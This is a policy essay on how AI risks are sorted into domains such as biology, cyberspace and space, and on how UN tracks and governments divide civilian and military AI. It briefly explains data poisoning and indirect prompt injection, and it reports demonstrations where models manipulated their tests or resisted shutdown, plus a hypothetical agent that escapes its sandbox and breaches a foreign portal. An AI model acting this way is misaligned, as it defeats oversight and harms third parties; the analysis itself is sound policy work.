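AI can add a lot of risk through a modest effect on information, even if practical barriers remain high. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 10% chance of getting the information right and then a 2% chance of succeeding at the practical work. Its overall chance is 0.2%. If AI raises only the first figure, to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1%. The group would still fail 99 times out of 100, but its chance of success would be five times as high. If AI also encouraged twice as many groups to try, the expected number of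 successes would be ten times as high.

A trial with novices provides little evidence about how much more harm an expert could do with AI, because a trained biologist who already has a laboratory has passed the barriers that stop a beginner.

AI can also help defenders by speeding up vaccine research and spotting unusual patterns of illness. But the Federation of American Scientists cautions that early-warning systems may have difficulty distinguishing natural outbreaks from engineered ones, especially when data are scarce. A government that wrongly blamed a rival for a natural epidemic could start a crisis.

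### Cyberspace

Cyber damage is usually easier to undo than biological damage. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of more than $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread far beyond its original target, and more than $10 trillion in economic losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither was an AI incident, but the thousandfold difference helps explain why biological risks meet the test of harm more clearly than cyber risks. A cyberattack that disrupted electricity or banking for longer could narrow the gap.

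Cyberspace is difficult to categorise because it is a warfighting domain, a civilian concern and a source of weakness in AI systems themselves. On the military side, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments named cyber defence among the opportunities when the UN asked for their views on military AI. Cyberattacks also commonly target hospitals and banks.

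The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples of security risks that set AI apart from other software. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if its user had written them.

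The UK government's *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* focused on cyber risks to AI and left aside most cyber risks from AI. This division is sensible because the remedies differ. A company that runs a model can check its training data and restrict what the model can do, while defence against AI-assisted hackers depends on everyone who runs software. But the two kinds of risk overlap in war, where a cyberattack on an AI system can have military effects. For example, an enemy might poison the data behind an army's intelligence software, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the effects could stay hidden until a crisis.

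#### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI can search software for security flaws and write code to exploit them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this lowers the cost of sustained, large-scale attacks on targets such as power grids, financial networks and hospitals. Even if attackers kept exploiting the same small share of known flaws, doubling the number of known flaws would double the number exploited.

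Finding a software flaw before an attacker does helps defenders only if someone repairs it. A model can search many programs at once, but the people who maintain each program have to check and repair every flaw the model reports. If AI found 5,000 flaws in a year and maintainers fixed 200, anyone else who found the other 4,800 could still exploit them.

The strategic effect on a state depends on how quickly it fixes software flaws compared with how quickly they are found. Faster discovery benefits a country that updates its systems within days, but gives rivals more ways into the systems of a country that takes a year. Dividing effects into general, military and domain-specific is not much help here, because an army and a hospital may run the same program, and one flaw can have military and civilian effects at once.

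### An agent that leaves its test environment

AI agents are models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Developers usually test them on a closed-off set of computers, where mistakes should do no harm. The Federation of American Scientists describes controlled demonstrations in which models with broad goals manipulated the conditions of their own tests or resisted being shut down. Critics reply that many of these set-ups were artificial and may have encouraged such behaviour.

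Such behaviour would be hard to categorise. Suppose, for example, that an agent escapes its test environment and, without being asked to, breaks into the health insurance portal of another country's government. The direct damage is minor, and the developer doesn't tell that government for three months.

The breach would be a general effect, because an unsafe model caused it and no armed force took part. It would also be domain-specific, because it happened in cyberspace and the remedies include ordinary security measures such as tighter permissions and better isolation. It would not be military, even if the agent had entered a defence ministry's network, because that label depends on who uses the AI and for what purpose, not on who is harmed.

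The three-month silence would matter more to relations between states than the choice of label. If the government discovered the intrusion itself during a dispute with a rival, its analysts might reasonably suspect the rival's intelligence service. The Federation of American Scientists notes that uncertainty about the source, intent and scope of a cyberattack can itself be destabilising, because a government must weigh the danger of escalation against that of doing nothing. An AI safety rule requiring developers to report such incidents within hours would reduce the risk, and its main strategic benefit would be diplomatic.

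### Outer space

Satellites carry messages, provide navigation signals, photograph the ground and detect missile launches. AI makes them more useful largely by searching the data they produce. Software can look for warships, missile launchers or flooded villages in far more images than human analysts could examine. Bruun and colleagues list intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among the military opportunities that governments described to the UN.

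Almost all of these gains appear outside the space domain. For example, an army finds an approaching column, a navy sees which submarines are in port, and an arms inspector counts launchers. But recording each gain only under its user could hide how many users depend on the same few satellites.

AI changes what an attacker can do within cyberspace itself, whereas in space it has so far mainly changed what people on the ground can do with data from space. This difference matters more than the fact that space supports every other domain. Computer networks do that too, so it isn't enough to rule out a separate category for space.

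A few effects are specific to orbit. An operator may let software steer a satellite away from a possible collision. If the satellite moves towards a rival's, the rival may suspect an attack, and there is no crew on board to ask. A collision would scatter debris that could stay in orbit for decades and threaten every country's satellites, including those that warn of nuclear attack. The obvious remedies are to announce manoeuvres in advance and keep a safe distance. These would be just as useful if humans did all the steering, so space does poorly on the test of remedies.

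Space can also affect how much armed forces rely on AI. The Federation of American Scientists observes that when an enemy jams satellite navigation, forces have to rely more on autonomy in the weapons and vehicles themselves. A problem with satellite signals can therefore also raise questions about autonomous weapons.

For most purposes, a "space" label on an effect should be enough. But effects in orbit deserve a small category of their own, because specialised operators have to deal with them and the harm could last for decades.

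### Four default risks and a report about convergence

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. Under the code, as CSET explains, they must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
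- cyber offence: the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging;
- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes. The four default risks do not include space or nuclear deterrence, because the code uses "nuclear" to mean an attack or accident that a model helps cause.

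The first risk combines weapons that have little in common. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, and a nuclear weapon requires materials that states guard closely. The grouping reflects how governments often assign all four to the same specialists, but a developer needs separate tests for each.

The four risks can be hard to tell apart, as the imaginary agent that broke into a government portal shows. Breaking into an outside system is a cyber matter, but the code's definition of cyber offence emphasises help to malicious actors, and nobody asked this agent to attack. Loss of control fits better, because the developer could not direct its agent reliably. The Federation of American Scientists uses a stricter definition of loss of control from the international AI safety assessment, under which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly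 or impossible. An agent that its developer could not direct reliably but could still switch off would not meet that definition.

The federation starts from the opposite principle to the code's: "AI risk does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". It argues that AI spreads methods from one field to another, ties together previously separate systems, and leaves people less time to intervene. But when it describes worst cases, it sorts them under biology, nuclear and radiological threats, cyber, information, and loss of control. This list is nearly the same as the EU's, except that it separates biology from nuclear threats and has no heading for chemical weapons.

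The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* does much the same. It criticises the habit of studying each technology in isolation, but has separate headings and recommendations for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. The institute, a campaigning organisation, also funded the federation's report, so the two organisations' agreement about convergence is not independent evidence for it. Their headings still suggest that even critics of domain categories find it hard to do without them.

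### The case for specialists

One reason for this is expertise. An engineer may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct or merely plausible. The EU code therefore requires the teams that test models to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as indications of sufficient knowledge. Someone who qualified this way to test for biological risks would not necessarily qualify to test for cyber offence.

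Remedies that work in one field can also be harmful in another. When researchers find a software flaw, they usually tell the maintainers privately and publish the details once a fix is ready. This works because an update can reach millions of computers in a day. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, so publishing a newly discovered biological weakness might help attackers long before people could be protected. A single disclosure rule for "dangerous AI findings" would therefore either withhold too much about software flaws or reveal too much about biological ones.

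Existing institutions are a further advantage. CNAS observed in 2024 that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of problems the US government already treats as high priorities, including nuclear escalation and biological attacks. Officials who work on those problems already have contacts, legal powers and experience that a new AI office would take years to build. The federation's review of safety research offers some support, since studies of air traffic control and aircraft carriers suggest that organisations can run dangerous systems safely for long periods if they are disciplined, watch for small failures and learn from them. Specialists are more likely to develop such habits than people who often switch subjects.

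### The case against separate treatment

The same review includes a less reassuring theory from the 1980s, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so closely linked that failures spread faster than operators can understand them. Having good specialists in each part may not prevent these accidents, because they arise from how the parts interact.

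Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100. If health officials and cyber officials assessed these risks separately, their estimates would total 10,100 deaths. But if the attack came during the epidemic, hospitals might lose patients' records when they were already full, and 15,000 people might die. Neither estimate would include the extra 4,900 deaths.

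The Federation of American Scientists makes a related point using a common formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI can increase all three factors at once. If it raised each by 20%, overall risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), but three offices that each tracked one factor would each report only a 20% increase. The federation cautions that the formula is a rule of thumb because the factors influence one another.

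The EU code requires developers, when they identify risks, to consider whether one could trigger others or set off a chain reaction. But a developer can examine only its own model in depth. It is unlikely to know that a hospital's back-up generator is broken or that two governments are close to war, so someone in government has to look for combinations of risks like these.

Exercises that bring together specialists from two fields are easier to organise when there are few categories. Four categories form six pairs, which a government could cover with six exercises. Ten categories would require 45 exercises, most of which would probably never take place. Biology and cyberspace are important enough to justify the extra exercises. A full category for space would mostly add exercises about satellites that the other specialists already use.

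## How do the UN and governments divide the subject, and what is left out?

The UN has four main tracks for AI: non-military AI, AI in the military domain, AI in nuclear command, and autonomous weapons. Few diplomatic meetings bring any two of these together. Cybersecurity has a separate, much older process.

Bruun and colleagues, who follow the UN talks for SIPRI, see "a clear separation" there between military and civilian AI. Civilian AI roughly corresponds to the general effects in Black and colleagues' scheme. The UN has taken nuclear command and autonomous weapons out of the military category and given them their own tracks.

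| Track | Mandate | Who takes part | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-military AI | Resolution 79/325: a Scientific Panel reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and a Global Dialogue discusses cooperation | 40 experts on the Panel; governments and other interested parties in the Dialogue | Resolution in August 2025; Panel appointments in early 2026; first Dialogue meeting due in July 2026 |
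| AI in the military domain | Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58: gather states' views, then hold an informal exchange | All member and observer states, the Red Cross, companies, academics and campaign groups | Secretary-General's report in June 2025; exchange in Geneva in June 2026 |
| AI in nuclear command | A 2025 resolution: states explore the dangers together, and nuclear powers keep humans in control | All member states | Committee vote in November 2025 |
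| Autonomous weapons | Work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement | The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, plus observers | Expert group since 2017; mandate for 2024–26; further talks until 2028 |

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. The Panel's reports should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, and one of its two chairs must come from a developing country. The Dialogue covers subjects such as safety, open models, human oversight and the gap between countries with and without AI. The United States did not attend the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. It argued that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse the technology.

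In 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, although 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons earlier that year. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. The states that replied saw opportunities in peacekeeping, logistics and more precise attacks that spare civilians, but worried about having less time for targeting decisions, losing human control, and widening the gap between strong and weak states.

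Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, but the Assembly agreed only to an exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States stayed away. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. But most participants agreed that more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly to discuss that autumn.

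### Four votes

The UN General Assembly does much of its work in committees that include all member states. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic matters, so sending a draft resolution to one or the other classes it as military or civilian.

| Resolution or draft | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (Assembly, December 2025) | 167 | 5 | 5 | 94% |
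| Autonomous weapons (Assembly, December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| AI in nuclear command (First Committee, November 2025) | 115 | 8 | 44 | 69% |
| Governance of non-military AI (Second Committee, November 2026) | 79 | 57 | 47 | 43% |

Someone who expected agreement to be easiest on civilian AI would have predicted nearly the opposite order.

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation now saw the resolution as a first step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. Supporters worried about losing human control over the use of force. Guterres had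 told the Security Council that autumn that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

The same five countries opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the text on military AI but abstained on autonomous weapons. China also abstained on autonomous weapons, but it neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained on it. A government's position on military AI in general therefore does not reliably indicate its position on a particular kind of military AI.

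The nuclear resolution covers the narrowest subject, yet 44 states abstained. A likely reason is that it called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control of their weapons, whereas the military AI resolution set up a discussion. Most nuclear-armed states have already said that humans will stay in control, so some of the resistance was probably to a UN resolution on the matter rather than to the principle.

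#### Russia's draft on civilian AI

Russia, which opposes binding rules for military AI, introduced the draft on civilian AI in November 2026. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and it covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The vote figures in the table above come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

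Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making the rules. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

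These reasons suggest that the low support had more to do with the draft and its sponsor than with the subject. The Assembly had agreed on the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote 15 months earlier. The episode also shows why a state might favour the distinction between civilian and military AI. Russia can press for a UN role in commercial AI, where American companies lead, while resisting one in military AI, where it is developing weapons itself.

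### How wide is "autonomous weapon"?

The oldest of the four tracks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has spent much of its time on a definition. The CCW is a 1981 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. Its expert group on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" has agreed that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. From 2024 the group's Dutch chairman kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. It contained a working characterisation of the weapons because the group had no agreed definition.

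Governments disagreed first about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, and pointed out that it is in the group's title and mandate. Most other states wanted to drop it. They argued that death is an effect of how a weapon is used, not a property of the weapon, and that the word could exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested keeping "lethal" in the text but explaining that it doesn't exclude a weapon merely because the weapon has no lethal effects or can be used without killing anyone.

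The second disagreement was about what the machine must do on its own. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and engage it. They said that a weapon has to identify targets before it can tell soldiers from civilians, and that without the word "identify" the text could also cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others preferred "select and engage". They argued that selecting already includes identifying, and that an extra condition might make the category too narrow.

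Four imaginary weapons show how much depends on these words.

| Weapon | "Select and engage" | "Identify, select and engage" | The longer wording, with "lethal" read strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone searches for crewed tanks, picks one and attacks it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An operator marks ten trucks, and a drone picks one and attacks it | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
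| A gun finds small uncrewed drones, picks one and shoots it down | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A missile flies to a target that an operator chose | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The marked trucks are a borderline case, because a lawyer could argue that the drone has to identify each truck again before hitting it. Real missiles can be less clear-cut than the one in the table, since some lock on to a target only after launch. A government that owns thousands of these missiles has an obvious reason to want the word "identify" in the text. The Red Cross proposal would cover the anti-drone gun again.

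Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical arguments reflect states' interests in a broad or narrow set of rules. The votes on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons support this, since three of the four countries that insisted on "lethal" voted against it and the fourth, China, abstained. But interests don't explain every position. Israel and the United States at first supported the Red Cross compromise, and the United Kingdom, a considerable military power, preferred the wider wording for what the machine does.

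#### Human control

By 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the chairman had put in the text as a compromise in an older dispute. Some governments had wanted "meaningful human control" over every use of such weapons, while others thought the necessary human involvement depended on the situation.

States then disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, at least implicitly. If so, an army that uses a weapon without it is already breaking the law, and a treaty would only spell that out. The United States considered it useful guidance on how to obey the law but not a requirement, in which case nobody has to provide it until states agree on a new rule.

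Many states also support dividing the weapons into two tiers. A treaty would ban those that no one can use in compliance with humanitarian law and set limits on the rest. This structure is sensible, but states disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

### From a rolling text to two more years of talks

The expert group had to finish by the end of 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project with links to campaigners, counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiations based on the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of all parties. A larger group of 130 states had at some point expressed support for a legally binding agreement.

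In most parliaments 55% support would be enough, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. If each of the 128 parties independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none objected would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. Real objections are far from independent, and a few states have a much higher than 1% chance of objecting.

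Opponents also took a large part in the discussion. At the March 2026 session, Russia spoke more often than any other country. Among the 26 most active states, 13 supported a binding agreement, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that Russia, the United States and their allies had tried to water it down. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. A post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

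When rivals accept a definition after years of dispute, each may have a different reading in mind. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report is a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it understates the progress that states had made.

#### The November conference

Supporters of binding rules make a moral argument as well as a legal one. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August the two organisations jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. He asked the convention's review conference in November for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*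 (2026). Opponents reply that existing law is enough and that experts should keep working out how it applies.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin, but the effort failed. On the Friday, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026) described Russia as holding up the talks, which ended the next day with an agreement to continue for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

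Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty. The critics have the better case on the question that matters most to both sides, which is whether an agreement would be binding. The 2024–26 mandate had left that open, and three years of work did not settle it. Supporters did gain a more developed text and a date.

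States could take the subject to another forum. The General Assembly decides by vote, and governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN, so a Russian objection would not block either route. But Russia, China and the United States never joined those two treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out countries developing the most advanced systems.

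### What falls between the tracks

The most developed talks, those of the expert group on autonomous weapons, cover only a small part of military AI. If officers approved the targets of the Maven system in the war on Iran, however quickly, it was not an autonomous weapon, and the group's years of work apply to it only indirectly. The June exchange in Geneva did discuss Maven and other decision-support systems, but it lasted three days and could not make decisions.

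A second gap concerns commercial models that armies adopt. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue deal with non-military AI, and the resolutions on military AI leave out the civilian domain. If a widely used language model tended to drop words such as "possibly" when summarising reports, the Panel could examine the effect on hospital records, and diplomats in the military track could discuss the effect on intelligence summaries. Neither group has a clear mandate to trace the fault from the company's training methods to the summaries a minister reads, although the remedy may be a change in training that only the company can make.

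Armed groups also fit this division badly. A militia that turns a commercial drone into a self-guiding weapon uses civilian AI for a purpose that the non-military track excludes. States can discuss the militia under military AI or autonomous weapons, but civilian companies would have to carry out most of the possible remedies, such as checks on customers.

Police use of autonomous weapons is a similar problem, because the CCW talks concentrate on humanitarian law, which applies mainly in armed conflict. When 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for informal consultations on these weapons, many welcomed the chance to discuss human rights outside war, including police use, and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. They could discuss these subjects because the General Assembly's mandate is wider than the convention's. Most still saw the New York consultations as adding to the CCW talks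 in Geneva rather than replacing them.

Economic effects are the largest omission. The Global Dialogue can discuss unequal access to AI as a development problem. But if AI made one country's economy grow much faster than its neighbour's, no forum would cover the resulting shift in military power, because it would be a military effect with a civilian cause. The UN might not be able to do much about this. Still, several developing countries told the Security Council in 2025 that they feared being left behind, so they already see unequal access as a security matter.

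### Attempts to connect the tracks

#### The Security Council

The Security Council is the obvious place to discuss all of these together, because it is responsible for international peace and security whether a threat comes from an army or a software company. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, organised in turn by the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea. The 2025 debate covered misuse, loss of human control and the use of AI to promote peace, but South Korea did not seek any decision.

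On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep AI's implications for the Council's work under review. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the four countries avoided taking a position on how to govern AI because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it. It adds that diplomats treat AI and cyber governance as separate issues, though the technologies are closely connected.

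The Council can at least hear from people outside the usual tracks. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 a Microsoft executive told it the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours. That is useful for diplomats to know, but the Council is unlikely to go much beyond hearings, because the United States and Russia can each veto its resolutions and both have opposed UN action on military AI.

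#### UNIDIR's new centre

In summer 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes it as the UN's first permanent platform on these subjects. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, said the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money. Yet two of these countries voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI. Governments may find it easier to fund research than to accept a process that could produce rules.

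Two of the centre's projects address the gaps directly. One is a voluntary framework for companies, which Geiss justified on the grounds that their design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within the law. The other concerns armed groups, which he said were already using AI for planning and logistics. The centre also planned to open a forum in October for people from every relevant sector, but Geiss was vague about what it would do. A research institute can bring software companies and disarmament diplomats together, but it can't require them to change anything.

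#### Two rivals and two series of summits

The United States and China could connect the civilian and military categories without the UN. Geiss cited a proposal from September 2026 for the two countries to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that might threaten national security. If they build it, they could use the same channel to report an unsafe civilian model or a military accident. This would be more useful than having to classify a problem before reporting it, since a government that detects a strange intrusion may not know for days which kind it is.

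Governments have copied the UN's division in their summits. The meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 are mainly about civilian AI, while a separate series, REAIM, covers responsible military use. The Paris summit of February 2025 was a partial exception because it produced both a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which 62 states, the African Union and the EU signed, and a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

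### How governments divide AI at home

The EU has started to combine civilian and military AI in its industrial policy. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages companies and public bodies to use AI in their daily work, and defence is one of its 11 flagship sectors. The Commission wants to speed up AI for command and situational awareness (knowing where forces are and what they are doing) and to provide highly secure computing power. Bruun and colleagues see this as a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military and civilian AI.

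The departure is only partial, because the EU now promotes civilian and military AI together, but the EU AI Act still excludes military uses. A company could develop a system with encouragement under the strategy and sell it to an army whose use of it falls outside the Act. This combination may well help European industry, but it also makes the missing safeguards more important, because the strategy is meant to increase use.

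The United States treats civilian and military AI as one competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The same part of the plan calls for less regulation of companies and for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". Another part calls for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. This outlook helps explain the American votes at the UN, since a government that thinks rules on either kind of AI would slow it down has little reason to care which committee proposes them.

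China has been more willing to promote international governance. Its own action plan, also from July 2025, is largely about cooperation between states and help for poorer countries, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its abstention and its defence of the word "lethal" suggest that it has been more cautious about autonomous weapons. Like Russia, it seems more willing to support international work on AI in general than on particular weapons.

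### Should the tracks stay separate?

The main argument for separate tracks is that they stop a dispute in one from blocking the rest. Suppose states have a 90% chance of agreeing on help for poorer countries and a 20% chance of agreeing on autonomous weapons. If they had to accept both or neither, the chance of any agreement would be at most 20%. The Assembly might never have created the Scientific Panel in 2025 if the Panel's mandate had included weapons.

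And keeping civilian and military AI separate shields civilian work from secrecy. Researchers on a panel about hospitals and schools can publish their data and criticise one another's methods. If they also studied missile warning, governments would withhold much of the evidence and might try to control who sat on the panel. Disarmament diplomats also have knowledge that others lack. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva for the exchange on military AI partly because the long debate on autonomous weapons had built expertise there.

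Giving each subject its own forum leaves gaps, and the cost of taking part can exclude the poorest states from most of the forums. Each new forum requires diplomats, travel and preparation, and some countries have no permanent mission in Geneva. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

Even when tracks are separate, delay in one can still hold up another. In 2025 the Assembly scheduled no new meetings on autonomous weapons, apparently because states were waiting for the expert group's outcome. The group's talks will now last until 2028, and governments that dislike the wider discussion of military AI could use them as a reason to delay that too.

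Merging the negotiations would probably make things worse, since it would give opponents of weapons rules more to block. Sharing evidence would be easier. If the Scientific Panel found that a class of models becomes unreliable with unfamiliar data, the Assembly could pass that finding to the diplomats who discuss military AI, without asking the Panel to study weapons. The diplomats would still have to work out what the finding means for armies, but they could start before any army disclosed a software failure.
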